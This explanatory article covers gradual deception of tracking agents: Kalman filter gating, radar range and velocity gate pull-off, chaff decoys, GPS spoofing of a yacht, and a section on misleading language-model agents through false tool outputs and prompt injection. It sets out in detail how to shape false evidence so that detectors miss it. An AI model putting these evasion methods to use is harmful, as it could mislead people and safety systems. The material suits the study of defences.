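# Gradual deception of an AI agent's world model

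## How an agent tracks the world, and why small lies can pass

Gradual deception means misleading an agent by feeding it false evidence in steps small enough to pass for ordinary noise or change. The agent can be a radar that follows an aircraft, a ship's autopilot, or a language model that looks things up and acts on what it finds. Each keeps a world model, which is its whole working picture of its situation, stored as numbers, text or memory. The part that describes the present, such as a current position or market price, is the state estimate. Because an agent acts on this estimate rather than the truth, an adversary who controls some of the evidence can steer the agent without breaking into it.

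A ship's navigation computer would discard a position reading three miles away from the one it received a second earlier, because no ship moves that fast. But if the reported position shifts sideways by a metre every few seconds, each reading looks like the effect of wind or current, and the computer follows it. *Strategies to Inject Spoofed Measurement Data to Mislead Kalman Filter* (Zhang, Zhou and Tokekar, 2018) measures this difference in a simulation. An observer tracks a moving target from noisy position measurements, which the target falsifies to push the observer's estimate three units off. When the target applied the whole shift at once, the observer's detector raised an alarm in all 1000 runs. When the target spread the same shift over 15 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 267 runs, and over 30 steps, in 118. The detector's false-alarm rate was about 11%, so it would have raised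 about 110 alarms without any attack, and an operator could not have told the slowest attack from normal operation.

### Predict, measure, correct

Machines usually track a quantity by repeatedly predicting its next value, measuring it, and correcting the prediction by some fraction of the difference. The standard algorithm for this is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960 and which is still widely used. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) counted 18 papers from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 on locating a vehicle with several sensors, and 14 of them used some form of the filter.

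In one dimension the filter needs only a few lines. It holds an estimate $\hat{x}$ and a variance $P$, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. The prediction step adds the expected movement $u$ to the estimate, and adds a variance $Q$ for movement that nobody can foresee:

$$\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} + u, \qquad P^- = P + Q$$

Then a measurement $z$ arrives, with its own noise variance $R$. The difference between the measurement and the prediction, $\nu = z - \hat{x}^-$, is the innovation. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction $K$ of the innovation, and that fraction is the gain:

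$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\nu, \qquad P = (1-K)P^-$$

*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) derives the formula for the gain from the problem of averaging readings from two imperfect thermometers on the same computer chip. The worse thermometer still carries some information, so its reading should be kept. The weighted average with the smallest variance gives each thermometer a weight inversely proportional to its variance. The Kalman filter computes the same average, with the prediction in place of one thermometer. The gain moves towards one as the sensor becomes more precise, and towards zero as the prediction does.

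*A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) illustrates the cycle with a robot on a straight track. The robot starts at zero with an estimated speed of 4 metres per second, and a sensor reports its position every half second. The filter predicts a position of 2.0 metres and the sensor reports 1.8, an innovation of −0.2. Because the starting estimate is very uncertain and the sensor is good, the gain on position is about 0.97, and the new position estimate is 1.81 metres. The robot has no speed sensor, but the filter also lowers the estimated speed to about 3.92 metres per second, because a robot that falls short of its predicted position is probably also slower than expected. A false position reading would change the speed estimate in the same way, and the filter would use that estimate in its next prediction.

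This arithmetic does not account for an adversary who falsifies readings. Pei and colleagues distinguish random error, which scatters readings around the truth, from systematic error, which shifts them all to one side. Averaging many readings reduces the random error but not the systematic error, which the usual form of the filter assumes is absent. An adversary introduces systematic error, and the filter's own uncertainty, $P$, does not reveal it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the gain and the variance in a linear filter depend on the model and the starting uncertainty, not on the measurements.

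### The gate, and what it is centred on

Real sensors sometimes produce nonsense, so engineers put a gate in front of the correction step: a window around the prediction inside which the agent accepts evidence. The width of the window has to fit the noise. An innovation of five metres is alarming from a laser and unremarkable from a cheap satellite receiver. The usual test therefore divides the squared innovation by its expected variance, $S = P^- + R$, and compares the result with a threshold:

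$$\frac{\nu^2}{S} \le \tau$$

If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the quantity on the left follows a chi-squared distribution, so the check is called a chi-squared test. Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual threshold for a single measured quantity. Honest readings produce a value above it 5% of the time. Some systems discard a reading that fails the test, and others apply only part of the correction.

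The test's weakness is that it compares new evidence with the agent's own prediction, because the agent has nothing better to compare it with. Once the prediction is wrong, the range of evidence the test accepts is centered on the wrong value.

If a filter has settled at $P^- = 1$ and $R = 3$ (in square metres), its gain is one quarter, $S$ is 4 and the gate extends 3.92 metres to either side of the prediction. A single false reading 20 metres from the prediction scores 100 on the test and fails. If the adversary instead places each false reading 2 metres ahead of the current prediction, then, ignoring random noise for now, each reading scores 1, passes and moves the estimate forward by half a metre.

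| Step | Error of the prediction (m) | False reading, distance from truth (m) | Test score of the false reading | Test score an honest reading would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.06 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 40 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 1 | 95.1 |

After step 40 the estimate is 20 metres off, the same distance that the filter rejected as a single jump. More seriously, the last column shows that from step 9 onwards an accurate reading would fail the test, so the gate would reject the readings that could correct the estimate.

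Zhang and colleagues derive the general rule behind the table. In one dimension, if the false reading at step $t$ lies a distance $\epsilon_t$ from the truth, the error $e$ of the estimate develops as

$$e_t = (1-K)\,e_{t-1} + K\epsilon_t$$

Left alone, an error fades, since each honest reading shrinks it by the factor $1-K$. So the adversary has to keep lying, and the agent recovers if honest readings return while they still fit through the gate. (How far the error can ultimately go depends on the system under attack, and in some systems it has no limit.)

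Noise makes the adversary's job harder than the table suggests. If the false readings still contain ordinary measurement noise and average 2 metres ahead, which is one standard deviation of the innovation, they fail the test about 17% of the time instead of 5%. An operator who counts alarms would notice. At half a metre ahead, the failure rate is just under 6%, but the walk takes several times as long. Zhang's simulated target made the same trade when it went from 15 steps to 30, taking longer to avoid alarms.

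An agent can notice that its innovations lean to one side if it keeps a running tally, and detectors with memory exist for this purpose. But it has to be careful about which innovations it counts. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Barak Or, 2025) shows that the readings that pass a gate always fit the model's predictions better than the full stream does, even with no attacker and a perfect model. With one measured quantity and the 3.841 threshold, the paper's formula gives accepted readings an average score of about 0.76, compared with 1 for the full stream. A health check based only on accepted readings therefore partly measures the effect of the gate, and a system that tunes itself on those readings alone will set its noise level too low and may begin to reject valid measurements.

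Narrowing the gate doesn't solve the problem either. Ships turn and prices move, so an agent that rejects every unexpected change soon loses track of the world. Chiani and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in choosing $Q$. If $Q$ is too small, the filter converges slowly or drifts from the truth, and if it is too large, the estimates jump around. Checking the estimate against a source the adversary cannot influence would resolve this.

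### Capture and walk-off

An attack of this kind has two stages. During capture, the agent begins to follow the adversary's signal instead of the true one. During walk-off, the adversary moves the captured estimate away from the truth in small steps. Radar engineers call this manoeuvre gate pull-off. *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, by Psiaki and Humphreys, gives the clearest general description, using satellite navigation. A transmitter first aligns its false signals exactly with the true ones, at low power, so that they carry the same information. It raises its power until the receiver's tracking circuits lock onto the false signals, then smoothly draws them away from the true ones without the receiver ever losing lock. A cruder adversary can jam the receiver and let it lock onto the strongest signal when it searches again, but the interruption is a clue to the attack.

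The gentler method requires the adversary to receive the true signals and to know where the victim is relative to the transmitter, or the false signals will not line up. The false signals must also be consistent with each other, because a satellite receiver that measures its distance to five or more satellites can check whether those distances fit a single position. A spoofer must therefore shift all of them together, as if the receiver had moved. According to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026), when only some of the signals are false, the estimate may settle on a biased position with more uncertainty or fail to settle, and the outcome is hard to predict. The receiver reliably arrives at a false but internally consistent state only when every measurement comes from the adversary.

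Knowing how the agent works also helps an attacker, though perhaps less than defenders would hope. In Zhang's simulation, a target that knows the observer's starting estimate and uncertainty can calculate the whole sequence of lies in advance. Without that knowledge, it can produce the intended error only on average. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, assumes an adversary who knows the structure of a drone's estimator, which open-source flight software can reveal, but not the full physics of the drone. A computer search then looked for the false satellite readings that did the most damage while still passing the estimator's consistency test. Sending such readings is a stealthy attack, meaning one that shapes false evidence so that a given detector raises few or no extra alarms.

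In Panda's simulations, these readings cut the share of successful missions from about 98% to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. Detection over short windows scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, compared with nearly 1.0 for a cruder, oscillating attack. A neural network that examined whole flights flagged about 100% of those under the cruder attack but only 10–15% of those under the stealthy one. The stealthy attack did more damage than the visible anomaly would suggest because the drone uses its estimated position to steer around other aircraft, and near an obstacle a modest error is enough to cause a collision. The flights were simulated and used one learned controller, so the exact rates may not carry over to other drones.

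Some agents can be deceived with less care. Argo and colleagues report that smartphones have limited resistance to abrupt changes of position, even when the change conflicts with their history or other sensor data.

### What a language-model agent has instead

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a database, and act on the results. Its picture of the world is spread over several places rather than held in a single variable $\hat{x}$. The model's weights, which are fixed in training, hold general knowledge, such as what a barrel of oil is and roughly what one used to cost. The context is the text the model is processing, including the conversation so far. Tool outputs, the data returned by a search, database or program, enter the context as they arrive. Persistent memory consists of notes that the agent stores and rereads in later turns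 or sessions. The nearest thing to a state estimate is the information about the present in the context, with the weights filling any gaps.

Engineers can mostly leave aside the question of whether an AI agent believes anything. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" to mean a commitment, grounded in evidence, that a system stores and updates and that influences what it does next. By this definition, a purchasing agent believes that copper costs a certain amount if it quotes that price and places orders based on it.

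The agent usually lacks an explicit gate. When a tool returns a price, no component computes a predicted price, an expected variance and a score. The model may well flag a price a hundred times too high because of its training, but nobody has set the threshold for this, and the false-alarm rate is unknown until someone measures it. Li and colleagues argue that current agent systems have no interface for checking whether good evidence supports a change of belief, whether the source is independent, or whether the change should spread to memory and to other agents. They propose an explicit record of beliefs, guarded by a "Cognitive Firewall" that limits or rejects updates backed by weak evidence and strong psychological pressure. The proposal is a design, and they list false positives and scale among the problems still to solve. Even with the firewall, an unremarkable false price from a normally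 reliable tool would probably pass, since it looks well supported and applies no pressure.

A language model has an advantage over a Kalman filter, which folds each reading into a running estimate and keeps no copy. The model's context keeps the old readings, so the agent can in principle go back, notice that a price has crept up 30% in small steps, and ask why. It loses that chance when it compresses the history into a summary or a memory note. Li and colleagues describe how an early error, once stored as an assumption, can later look like corroboration. The agent then judges new evidence against its own earlier mistake, much as the gate in the table came to favour the false position.

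Measuring a belief is harder in a text-based agent than in a filter, whose belief can be printed as a number. The simplest method is to ask the model the same question before and after it sees the false evidence and compare the answers. A second method is to ask for a probability, or read one off the model's output, which can reveal a shift before the answer changes. A third is to watch a choice that depends on the fact, such as whether the agent buys at the quoted price. These methods can disagree, since a model may repeat a claim because it is in the context and still not act on it. Li and colleagues note that it is difficult to distinguish what a model believes from what it merely repeats or makes up, and that its implicit confidence is not stable when its instructions change. Choices are closest to what matters in deployment, but they also depend on the agent's goals and caution, so a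 changed choice alone does not prove that the belief changed.

Whichever measure experimenters pick, they need to compare against a run without the false evidence, because language models show belief drift (a change over time in what they assert or act on) even without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues defined the success of their attack as the distance between the estimate with the false signals and the estimate the same filter would have reached without them.

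Deceiving an agent about facts is different from trying to change its goal. If a corrupted tool reports a false copper price, the purchasing agent's goal is still to buy cheaply, but it makes bad purchases. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's funds elsewhere, the adversary is trying to change what the agent has been told to do. This is usually called prompt injection, and Li and colleagues list it separately from falsified documents. The two can overlap, since injected text can also contain false claims, but they call for different defences because a filter that removes commands from incoming data won't catch a wrong number.

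## Radar jamming and decoys that draw a tracker off its target

When a missile battery locks its radar onto an aircraft, the radar continuously estimates the aircraft's position and speed, and the aircraft's crew want that estimate to be wrong. The deceiver is usually the party defending itself. A threatened aircraft or ship needs to keep the enemy's radar pointed at the wrong place long enough to get away, but it doesn't need to lead the radar to any particular false position.

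The crew could also drown out the echo with radio noise. Masters (1981), in *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation*, a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, compares the two approaches. Noise takes a lot of power because it has to be stronger than the echo, and the radar's operators usually notice it. A false echo needs much less power and can go unnoticed, but it has to match the real echo in frequency, pulse length and timing, which requires detailed, current knowledge of the radar.

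### How a radar holds a target

A pulse radar measures distance by timing an echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to about 150 metres of range. Once the radar has found a target, it opens a range gate, a short listening window around the time it expects the next echo, and ignores whatever arrives outside it. The range gate is similar to the statistical gate in a Kalman filter, but cruder.

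The radar splits its window in two to keep it on the target. Annulli explains in *Range Gate Pull-Off (RangeDeception)* that an early gate collects the energy that arrives in the first half and a late gate collects the rest. If both collect equal shares, the echo is in the middle. If the late gate collects more, a control loop moves the window later until the shares are equal again. The radar therefore follows the centre of whatever energy falls inside the window.

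A second circuit, the automatic gain control, compensates for changes in signal strength. The power of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft that halves its distance returns an echo sixteen times as powerful. The circuit turns the receiver's amplification down when the signal is strong and up when it is weak, which keeps the output at a usable level. This works well when the window contains only the true echo. But if a stronger signal enters, the circuit lowers the amplification for everything, including the true echo.

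Neither circuit can distinguish an echo from a good copy of one. A digital radio-frequency memory makes such copies by recording the incoming pulse, storing it as samples and retransmitting it with whatever delay, strength or frequency shift the operator has programmed. According to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025), engineers developed these memories in the 1990s because older repeaters worked poorly against the signal processing that radars had adopted in the 1970s. That processing boosts any signal that closely resembles the radar's own pulse, so a near-exact copy gets the same boost as the real echo (USAFA ECE, *Active Deception*, a US Air Force Academy course text).

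### Pulling the range gate away

Range gate pull-off is the standard technique against a radar that has locked on to an aircraft. In the first stage, called capture, the aircraft's jammer immediately returns a copy of each radar pulse, so the copy overlaps the true echo. *AWSPNet* (2025) describes the two signals at this stage as essentially identical, so the radar generally cannot distinguish them.

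The jammer then strengthens the copy a little with each pulse. When the copy has four times the power of the true echo, the gate contains on average five times as much power as before. The gain control cuts the amplification to about a fifth, so the true echo comes out of the receiver at about a fifth of its former level. If the copy grows stronger still, the echo is lost in the background noise. The two signals can also reinforce or cancel each other, depending on how their waves line up. A copy with four times the power has twice the amplitude, so the combined signal can have anything from one to nine times the power of the echo alone. Annulli therefore stresses that the copy must keep a consistent phase from pulse to pulse.

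In the walk-off, the jammer delays each copy slightly more than the last. The false echo slides later in the window, more energy falls in the late gate, and the control loop moves the window to follow it. If the copy is four times as strong as the true echo and has moved 30 metres, the centre of the energy lies 24 metres beyond the aircraft. The true echo drifts towards the edge of the window and eventually out of it.

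The simplest version moves the false target away at a constant speed. If $R^t$ is the true range, $v_{po}$ the pull-off speed and $t_0$ the moment when the pull begins, the false range is

$$R^d = R^t + v_{po}\,(t - t_0)$$

and the extra delay the jammer needs is twice the difference in range divided by the speed of light. Take an aircraft 20 kilometres away that approaches at 250 metres per second, with a pull-off speed of 50 metres per second.

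| Time since the pull began (s) | True range (m) | Added delay (µs) | False range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 19,250 | 1 | 19,400 |
| 6 | 18,500 | 2 | 18,800 |
| 12 | 17,000 | 4 | 17,600 |

The false target still approaches the radar, at 200 metres per second instead of 250, so its motion looks normal. If the window follows the false echo and extends 100 metres to either side, the true echo falls outside it after two seconds.

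Finally the jammer switches off, leaving the window empty. The radar usually coasts, moving the window at the last speed it estimated, which is also false. In the example, the error is 600 metres at switch-off and grows by 50 metres for every second of coasting. The radar then has to search for the aircraft. After the radar finds the aircraft again, the jammer can repeat the sequence. Masters adds that breaking the automatic lock often forces an operator to track by hand, which is usually less accurate. The Air Force Academy text says the deception rarely ends a track permanently and mostly gains time.

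The jammer has to move the false echo slowly enough for the tracker's control loop to follow. If the echo moves faster than that, it leaves the window, and the window stays on the aircraft.

### Velocity gates, and why pulling inward is harder

Many radars also measure speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving target gives to an echo. They hold the target in a velocity gate, a narrow band of frequencies around the expected shift. Velocity gate pull-off works like the range version. The jammer first sends a stronger copy of the echo at the aircraft's true Doppler shift, then gradually changes the copy's frequency, so the gate follows a target that seems to speed up or slow down. When the jammer switches off, the gate is left at a frequency where there is no echo from the aircraft.

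The jamming signal's frequency may change only as fast as a real aircraft's motion could cause. *Radar Countermeasure and Effect Analysis for the Pull-Off Deceptive Jamming Signal* (Jang and Kim, 2020) bases this limit on a fighter's turn, when its speed relative to the radar changes fastest.

The range pulls described so far make the target seem farther away than it is. Pulling the range gate inward would also be useful, but the jammer would have to send the false echo before the radar's pulse arrives, so it must predict the pulse from earlier ones. If a radar sends one pulse every 1,000 microseconds, a jammer can send a false echo 999 microseconds after one pulse arrives, and the echo will appear 150 metres closer to the radar than the aircraft on the next pulse. As Masters points out, this works only while the interval stays constant. If the radar varies its interval at random by up to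 10 microseconds, the false echoes scatter over as much as 1.5 kilometres in either direction and form no believable track.

Changing the frequency or shape of each pulse has a similar effect, since a copy of the last pulse no longer matches the next. An outward pull can still work because the jammer can copy the current pulse and delay it. In their survey, Calatrava and colleagues rate outward pulls as still effective against radars that vary their frequency or pulse timing, and inward pulls as less practical. They also note that the radar may become less able to combine pulses when each one differs from the last.

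### Defences in a single radar

Radars can defend against this with leading-edge tracking, which relies on the fact that a copy cannot precede the pulse it copies. The radar follows the front edge of the first signal to arrive, rather than the centre of the energy in the window. Even a fast repeater needs some time to respond, and a delay of a tenth of a microsecond makes its copy appear 15 metres behind the aircraft. As the jammer adds delay, the copy falls farther behind, while the radar stays on the front edge.

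A jammer can get around this with a longer cover pulse, which Masters describes. The jammer times it from the previous radar pulse so that it starts before the true echo and ends after it, and the front edge the radar sees comes from the jammer. But the jammer must again predict when the next pulse will come, so a radar that varies its pulse timing also protects its leading-edge tracker. Jang and Kim add that leading-edge tracking doesn't help against an inward pull, and that it is hard to build into the tracking filters of modern electronically steered radars, which follow many targets at once.

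Another defence checks the change in range against the velocity given by the Doppler shift. In the worked example, the false range shrinks by 200 metres per second. If the jammer changes only the delay, the copy still carries the aircraft's Doppler shift, which corresponds to 250 metres per second, so the radar finds a disagreement of 50 metres per second. A more careful jammer defeats this check by pulling the range and velocity gates together, shifting the copy's frequency to match the changing range.

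Even a consistent false target may accelerate in a way no aircraft could, and Masters lists limits on acceleration as a further safeguard. With a constant pull-off speed, the false target's speed jumps by 50 metres per second when the pull begins, but a jammer can avoid this by starting gently. At a relative acceleration of 1 g, which is mild for a fighter, the false target is 600 metres from the aircraft after about 11 seconds. The limit can't be much lower than 1 g, or the radar would lose real aircraft whenever they turned.

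Memory tracking makes a radar less likely to follow a false echo. *Anti-vessel end-guidance radar ECCM against deception jamming of range gate pull off* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) describes memory tracking designed for the radar in the nose of an anti-ship missile. The radar first looks for signs of a pull-off, such as a change in the gain-control voltage, the size of the echo or the speed of the gate. It then moves the gate according to the target's remembered motion and watches through a narrow window. The false echo is moving away from the ship, so it leaves that window before the true echo does. For a while, the radar relies more on its earlier estimate than on new evidence. This works if the estimate was sound at the start and the target doesn't turn sharply in the meantime.

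Jang and Kim combined an alarm based on signal strength with predictions of range and velocity, and tested the method on a real radar. The alarm sounds if at least two of the three latest strength readings exceed the average of the four before them by a set factor. It requires two because a single strong reading could be an ordinary fluctuation. After an alarm, separate filters predict the target's range and velocity, and the radar treats any signal that departs too far from the prediction as jamming.

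The test used an electronically steered radar 51 metres from equipment that simulated both an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second and a jammer. The false echo was about 32 times as strong as the true one and took 15 seconds to pull away. With the countermeasure off, the radar followed the false echo and lost the aircraft when the jamming stopped. With it on, the radar tracked the aircraft until the end of the run, even though the jammer kept repeating its program. A 10-second velocity pull gave the same two outcomes. The paper reports that repeated tests with other settings also worked, but it gives no success rates and leaves the combined range and velocity pull to later research.

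The strength alarm compares each new reading with the average of recent ones, so it responds to sudden jumps. If a jammer raises its power slowly enough, the average rises too, and the ratio between them may never reach the threshold.

### Jamming a tracker that works in software

In many modern radars, the receiver produces a list of detections on each scan and software decides which to use. One common method, probabilistic data association, weights every detection inside the gate by how close it lies to the prediction, then corrects the estimate with the weighted average.

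A false detection can pull the estimate off the target even if it is no stronger than the true one. Suppose the true echo falls on the prediction and a false one lies one standard deviation away. The method weights them in proportion to $e^{0} = 1$ and $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. If we ignore the small weight reserved for the case that neither is real, the false echo gets 38% of the total, and the average moves 0.38 standard deviations towards it. The next prediction starts a little closer to the false target. Once the prediction passes the midpoint between the two echoes, the false one gets the larger weight.

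Wang, Han and Jiang (2025), in *Adversarial Range Gate Pull-Off Jamming Against Tracking Radar*, asked how much a jammer could gain by planning each step of the pull. In practice, they write, jammers mostly use a constant speed or a constant acceleration, with values based on expert experience. They gave their simulated jammer full knowledge of the radar's tracking software. A search program tested many sequences of delays on a local copy of the tracker, running each one 2,000 times to average out the noise, and kept improving the best ones. For comparison, they also searched for the best constant speed and the best constant acceleration. The jammer had 15 scans, one second apart.

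| Target's motion | Type of pull | Runs in which the true target left the gate | Average position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant speed | Optimised | 31.8% | 224 |
| | Constant speed | 28.0% | 153 |
| | Constant acceleration | 21.0% | 196 |
| Nearly constant acceleration | Optimised | 49.8% | 365 |
| | Constant speed | 38.9% | 223 |
| | Constant acceleration | 35.5% | 330 |

Planning increased the error more than it increased the chance of escape. Against the target with nearly constant speed, it raised the error by nearly half compared with the best constant-speed pull, but it raised the share of escapes by less than four percentage points. The aims of increasing the error and escaping conflict to some degree, so planning the jamming requires choosing how much weight to give each.

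Even the optimised jammer, which knew everything about the tracker, failed to push the true target out of the gate in at least half of the runs. However, the simulation left out one of a jammer's main advantages, which is that the false echo can suppress the true one through the radar's gain control. The simulated tracker weighed detections only by position and had a 99% chance of detecting the aircraft on every scan. A jammer in the field might do better because it has this advantage, or worse because it wouldn't know the radar's settings. The survey by Calatrava and colleagues describes work on jammers that don't know the settings and adjust their pull according to their measured success rate.

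Wang and colleagues took their approach from research on adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes small, calculated changes to a neural network's input so that it gives a wrong answer. In both fields, the attacker cannot easily observe how the victim responds, so they practice on a copy of the victim's system.

### Keeping several explanations alive

Averaging a true and a false echo produces a position where there may be nothing. Multiple-hypothesis tracking avoids this by postponing the decision about which echo is real. If two echoes appear, the tracker keeps one hypothesis in which the first comes from the aircraft, another in which the second does, and a third in which it missed the aircraft on this scan. For each hypothesis, the tracker estimates the aircraft's position, predicts the next scan, and raises or lowers the hypothesis's weight depending on how well the prediction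 matches the new echoes. The number of hypotheses multiplies with every scan, so the tracker has to discard the unlikely ones.

This helps against random false alarms, which rarely line up into a plausible path. A pull-off is harder to counter because the false echo moves as smoothly as the real one, so the tracker may end up with two good tracks and no basis for choosing between them. It could always treat the farther echo as false, but Calatrava, Ranganathan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* that this can cause large errors or a lost target when the jammer pulls inward or an ordinary false alarm appears.

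The proposed tracker assumes that a jammer on the aircraft produces false echoes in the same direction as the aircraft but at a different range. The adaptive version estimates this range offset together with the aircraft's position and velocity. It can then subtract the offset from the false echo's range to get a second measurement of the aircraft. A simpler version assumes a fixed offset of 70 metres with a wide margin of uncertainty.

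They tested both versions in 1,000 simulated runs of each scenario, with 100 scans per run, half a second apart. On each scan the radar received about 20 random false alarms in an area of one square kilometre. The aircraft flew straight in some scenarios and made three turns at 3 g in others, and the jammer pulled away at between 0.5 and 5 metres per second. They compared both versions with a tracker that had no protection against jamming and one that was given the correct identity of each echo.

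The jammer drew the unprotected tracker away from the aircraft. Both protected versions performed nearly as well as the fully informed tracker and were up to 20 metres more accurate than the unprotected one. They recovered within about five scans after each sharp turn. When two pull-offs ran at the same time, an extended version of the adaptive tracker added a separate offset for each.

The versions differed more in how well they detected the jamming. Once the false echo was more than about 100 metres from the aircraft, the version with a fixed offset put the probability of jamming near zero even though the jamming continued, while the adaptive version kept detecting the jammer. The fixed-offset version's position estimate remained good because the false echo was by then too far away to interfere.

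This kind of defence could make the radar less accurate when nobody is jamming it, so Calatrava and colleagues also ran the trackers without an attack. The unprotected tracker reached the theoretical limit of accuracy, and the protected versions nearly matched it after the tenth scan. In this test the aircraft moved exactly as the trackers' motion model predicted, so the result doesn't show whether the protection reduces accuracy when an aircraft manoeuvres and nobody is jamming the radar.

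The simulations also assumed that the radar could separate the two echoes and had a 98% chance of detecting each. They therefore cover the walk-off better than the capture, when the copy overlaps the true echo and the gain control may suppress the true echo. To avoid mistaking the aircraft for the jammer, the tracker also discards every hypothesis in which the false echo is nearer than the aircraft. An inward pull would violate that assumption, so the tracker relies on the radar's varied pulses to rule out such a pull.

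### Adding more radars

A single jammer has trouble deceiving two radars in different places. When the jammer delays its copies of the radar pulses, each radar places the false target too far away along its own line of sight. If two radars see an aircraft from directions at right angles and each range is 600 metres too long, they report false targets about 850 metres apart, while the true echoes give the same position at both radars. The survey by Calatrava and colleagues treats this disagreement as one of the inherent strengths of radar networks.

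Several jammers working together can defeat a radar network's consistency check. *Error-Constrained Entropy-Minimizing Strategies for Multi-UAV Deception Against Networked Radars* describes a group of drones that each create a false echo on the line running from one radar through the drone. The drones position themselves so that these lines meet at a single false point. The check then accepts the false track because all of the radars report the same position. This takes much more coordination than a single pull-off, since the drones need the radars' locations and must keep their own positions and timing in step. One remedy in the survey is to add passive radars, which receive signals but don't transmit, and to have the nodes compare what they receive.

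### Decoys and the centre of reflected power

A ship is too slow to get far while a missile's radar searches again, so it often needs to give the missile something else to follow. A seduction decoy draws an existing lock away from the real target. It may be an active device that transmits a strong false echo, such as one an aircraft tows on a cable. It may also be chaff, a cloud of thin conducting strips cut to half the radar's wavelength.

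The technique works because a radar cannot separate objects that lie too close together. If a ship and a decoy fall within the same resolution cell, the smallest area the radar can distinguish, the missile's seeker tends to aim at a point between them. That point is roughly their power-weighted centre:

$$x_c = \frac{P_s x_s + P_d x_d}{P_s + P_d}$$

Here $P_s$ and $P_d$ are the echo powers of the ship and the decoy, and $x_s$ and $x_d$ are their positions. If a chaff cloud opens 200 metres to the side of a ship and reflects three times as much power as the ship, the centre lies 150 metres from the ship and 50 metres from the cloud.

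The missile then completes the walk-off as it approaches, because its beam covers less width at shorter range. A seeker with a beam three degrees wide covers about 520 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres, so both objects fit inside. At 2 kilometres the beam covers only about 105 metres. If it still points at the centre, the cloud is just inside its edge and the ship is well outside, so the seeker now receives only the cloud. The decoy has to return a stronger echo than the ship for this to work. With a cloud half as strong as the ship, the centre would lie only 67 metres from the ship, and the cloud would drop out of the beam first. Annulli gives a distance of 100 to 400 metres for this use of chaff, and writes that the cloud must produce a large echo within a few seconds, after which the ship moves away from it. Wind and the ship's course also affect the result, and Kumar (1990), in *Defense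 of surface ships against anti ship missiles*, wrote a simulation to test chaff under different combinations of the two.

The same averaging can work against a jammer. If an aircraft spreads false echoes evenly in front of and behind itself, a radar that follows their centre finds the aircraft. *Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025) reports a chip that makes the pattern lopsided. In laboratory tests, it shifted the centre by up to 0.55 microseconds early or 0.6 microseconds late, equivalent to about 80 metres nearer or 90 metres farther in range.

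Leading-edge tracking and varied pulses do little against chaff, because the cloud is a real object that reflects whatever the radar sends and may well be nearer to the missile than the ship is. The seeker has to recognise that the cloud is the wrong kind of object. Chaff takes on the speed of the surrounding air almost at once, so a Doppler radar can distinguish it from a fast aircraft. This helps less with ships, whose speed may not differ much from the wind's. An active decoy can imitate any Doppler shift.

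A seeker can also pick out a ship among chaff and active decoys by how long the ship appears along the line of sight. *Statistics of Radial Ship Extent as Seen by a Seeker* (2014), from DSTO, Australia's defence research organisation, studies this length. It changes with the ship's heading, so the seeker has to allow for a range of values. Other researchers have compared how chaff and ships reflect differently polarised waves, or have tried to recover the ship's true direction from the mixed signal. The trade magazine *Military Technology* (2021) described a lively debate over whether chaff still works well enough as missile designers adopt millimetre-wave seekers.

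## A yacht and a drone steered by false GPS signals

Radar deception is usually meant to make a tracker lose its target, but false satellite signals can steer a ship or drone that navigates by them. In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They moved it hundreds of metres off its planned route while its electronic chart showed it on course.

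The yacht's captain, Andrew Schofield, took part willingly. *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, by Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, reports that he had heard Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas group, talk about making a small drone dive with false GPS signals, and had challenged him to try them on a superyacht. The test took place in international waters, about 30 miles off the Italian coast.

Civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate because their structure is public and they carry no encryption or signature that would let a receiver verify their source. Engineers call the transmission of false signals "spoofing".

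### How the crew's corrections moved the ship

The spoofer was a box the size of a briefcase. It received the true GPS signals through an antenna on the upper aft deck and sent false ones towards the ship's own antennas above the bridge. According to UT Austin, the spoofer gradually took over the ship's receivers without setting off any alarms on the navigation equipment.

The walk-off followed this capture and relied on how ships stay on a planned line. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, describe two control loops. In the inner loop, an autopilot uses a compass to hold the ship's heading. In the outer loop, either the crew or a second automatic system monitors the GPS position and adjusts the heading whenever the ship strays from that line.

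If $e$ is the ship's true sideways distance from the line and $e_m$ is where the spoofer wants it to be, the spoofer makes the receiver report

$$e_s = e - e_m$$

The crew steers until the reported distance $e_s$ is zero, which puts the ship at $e = e_m$. To move the ship 100 metres to the left, for example, the spoofer gradually makes it appear to drift 100 metres to the right. The crew corrects to the left, and the chart shows the ship back on its line, but the ship is now 100 metres to the left of it. "The ship actually turned, and we could all feel it," Humphreys said afterwards. The chart showed a straight line, but the wake behind the yacht was visibly curved.

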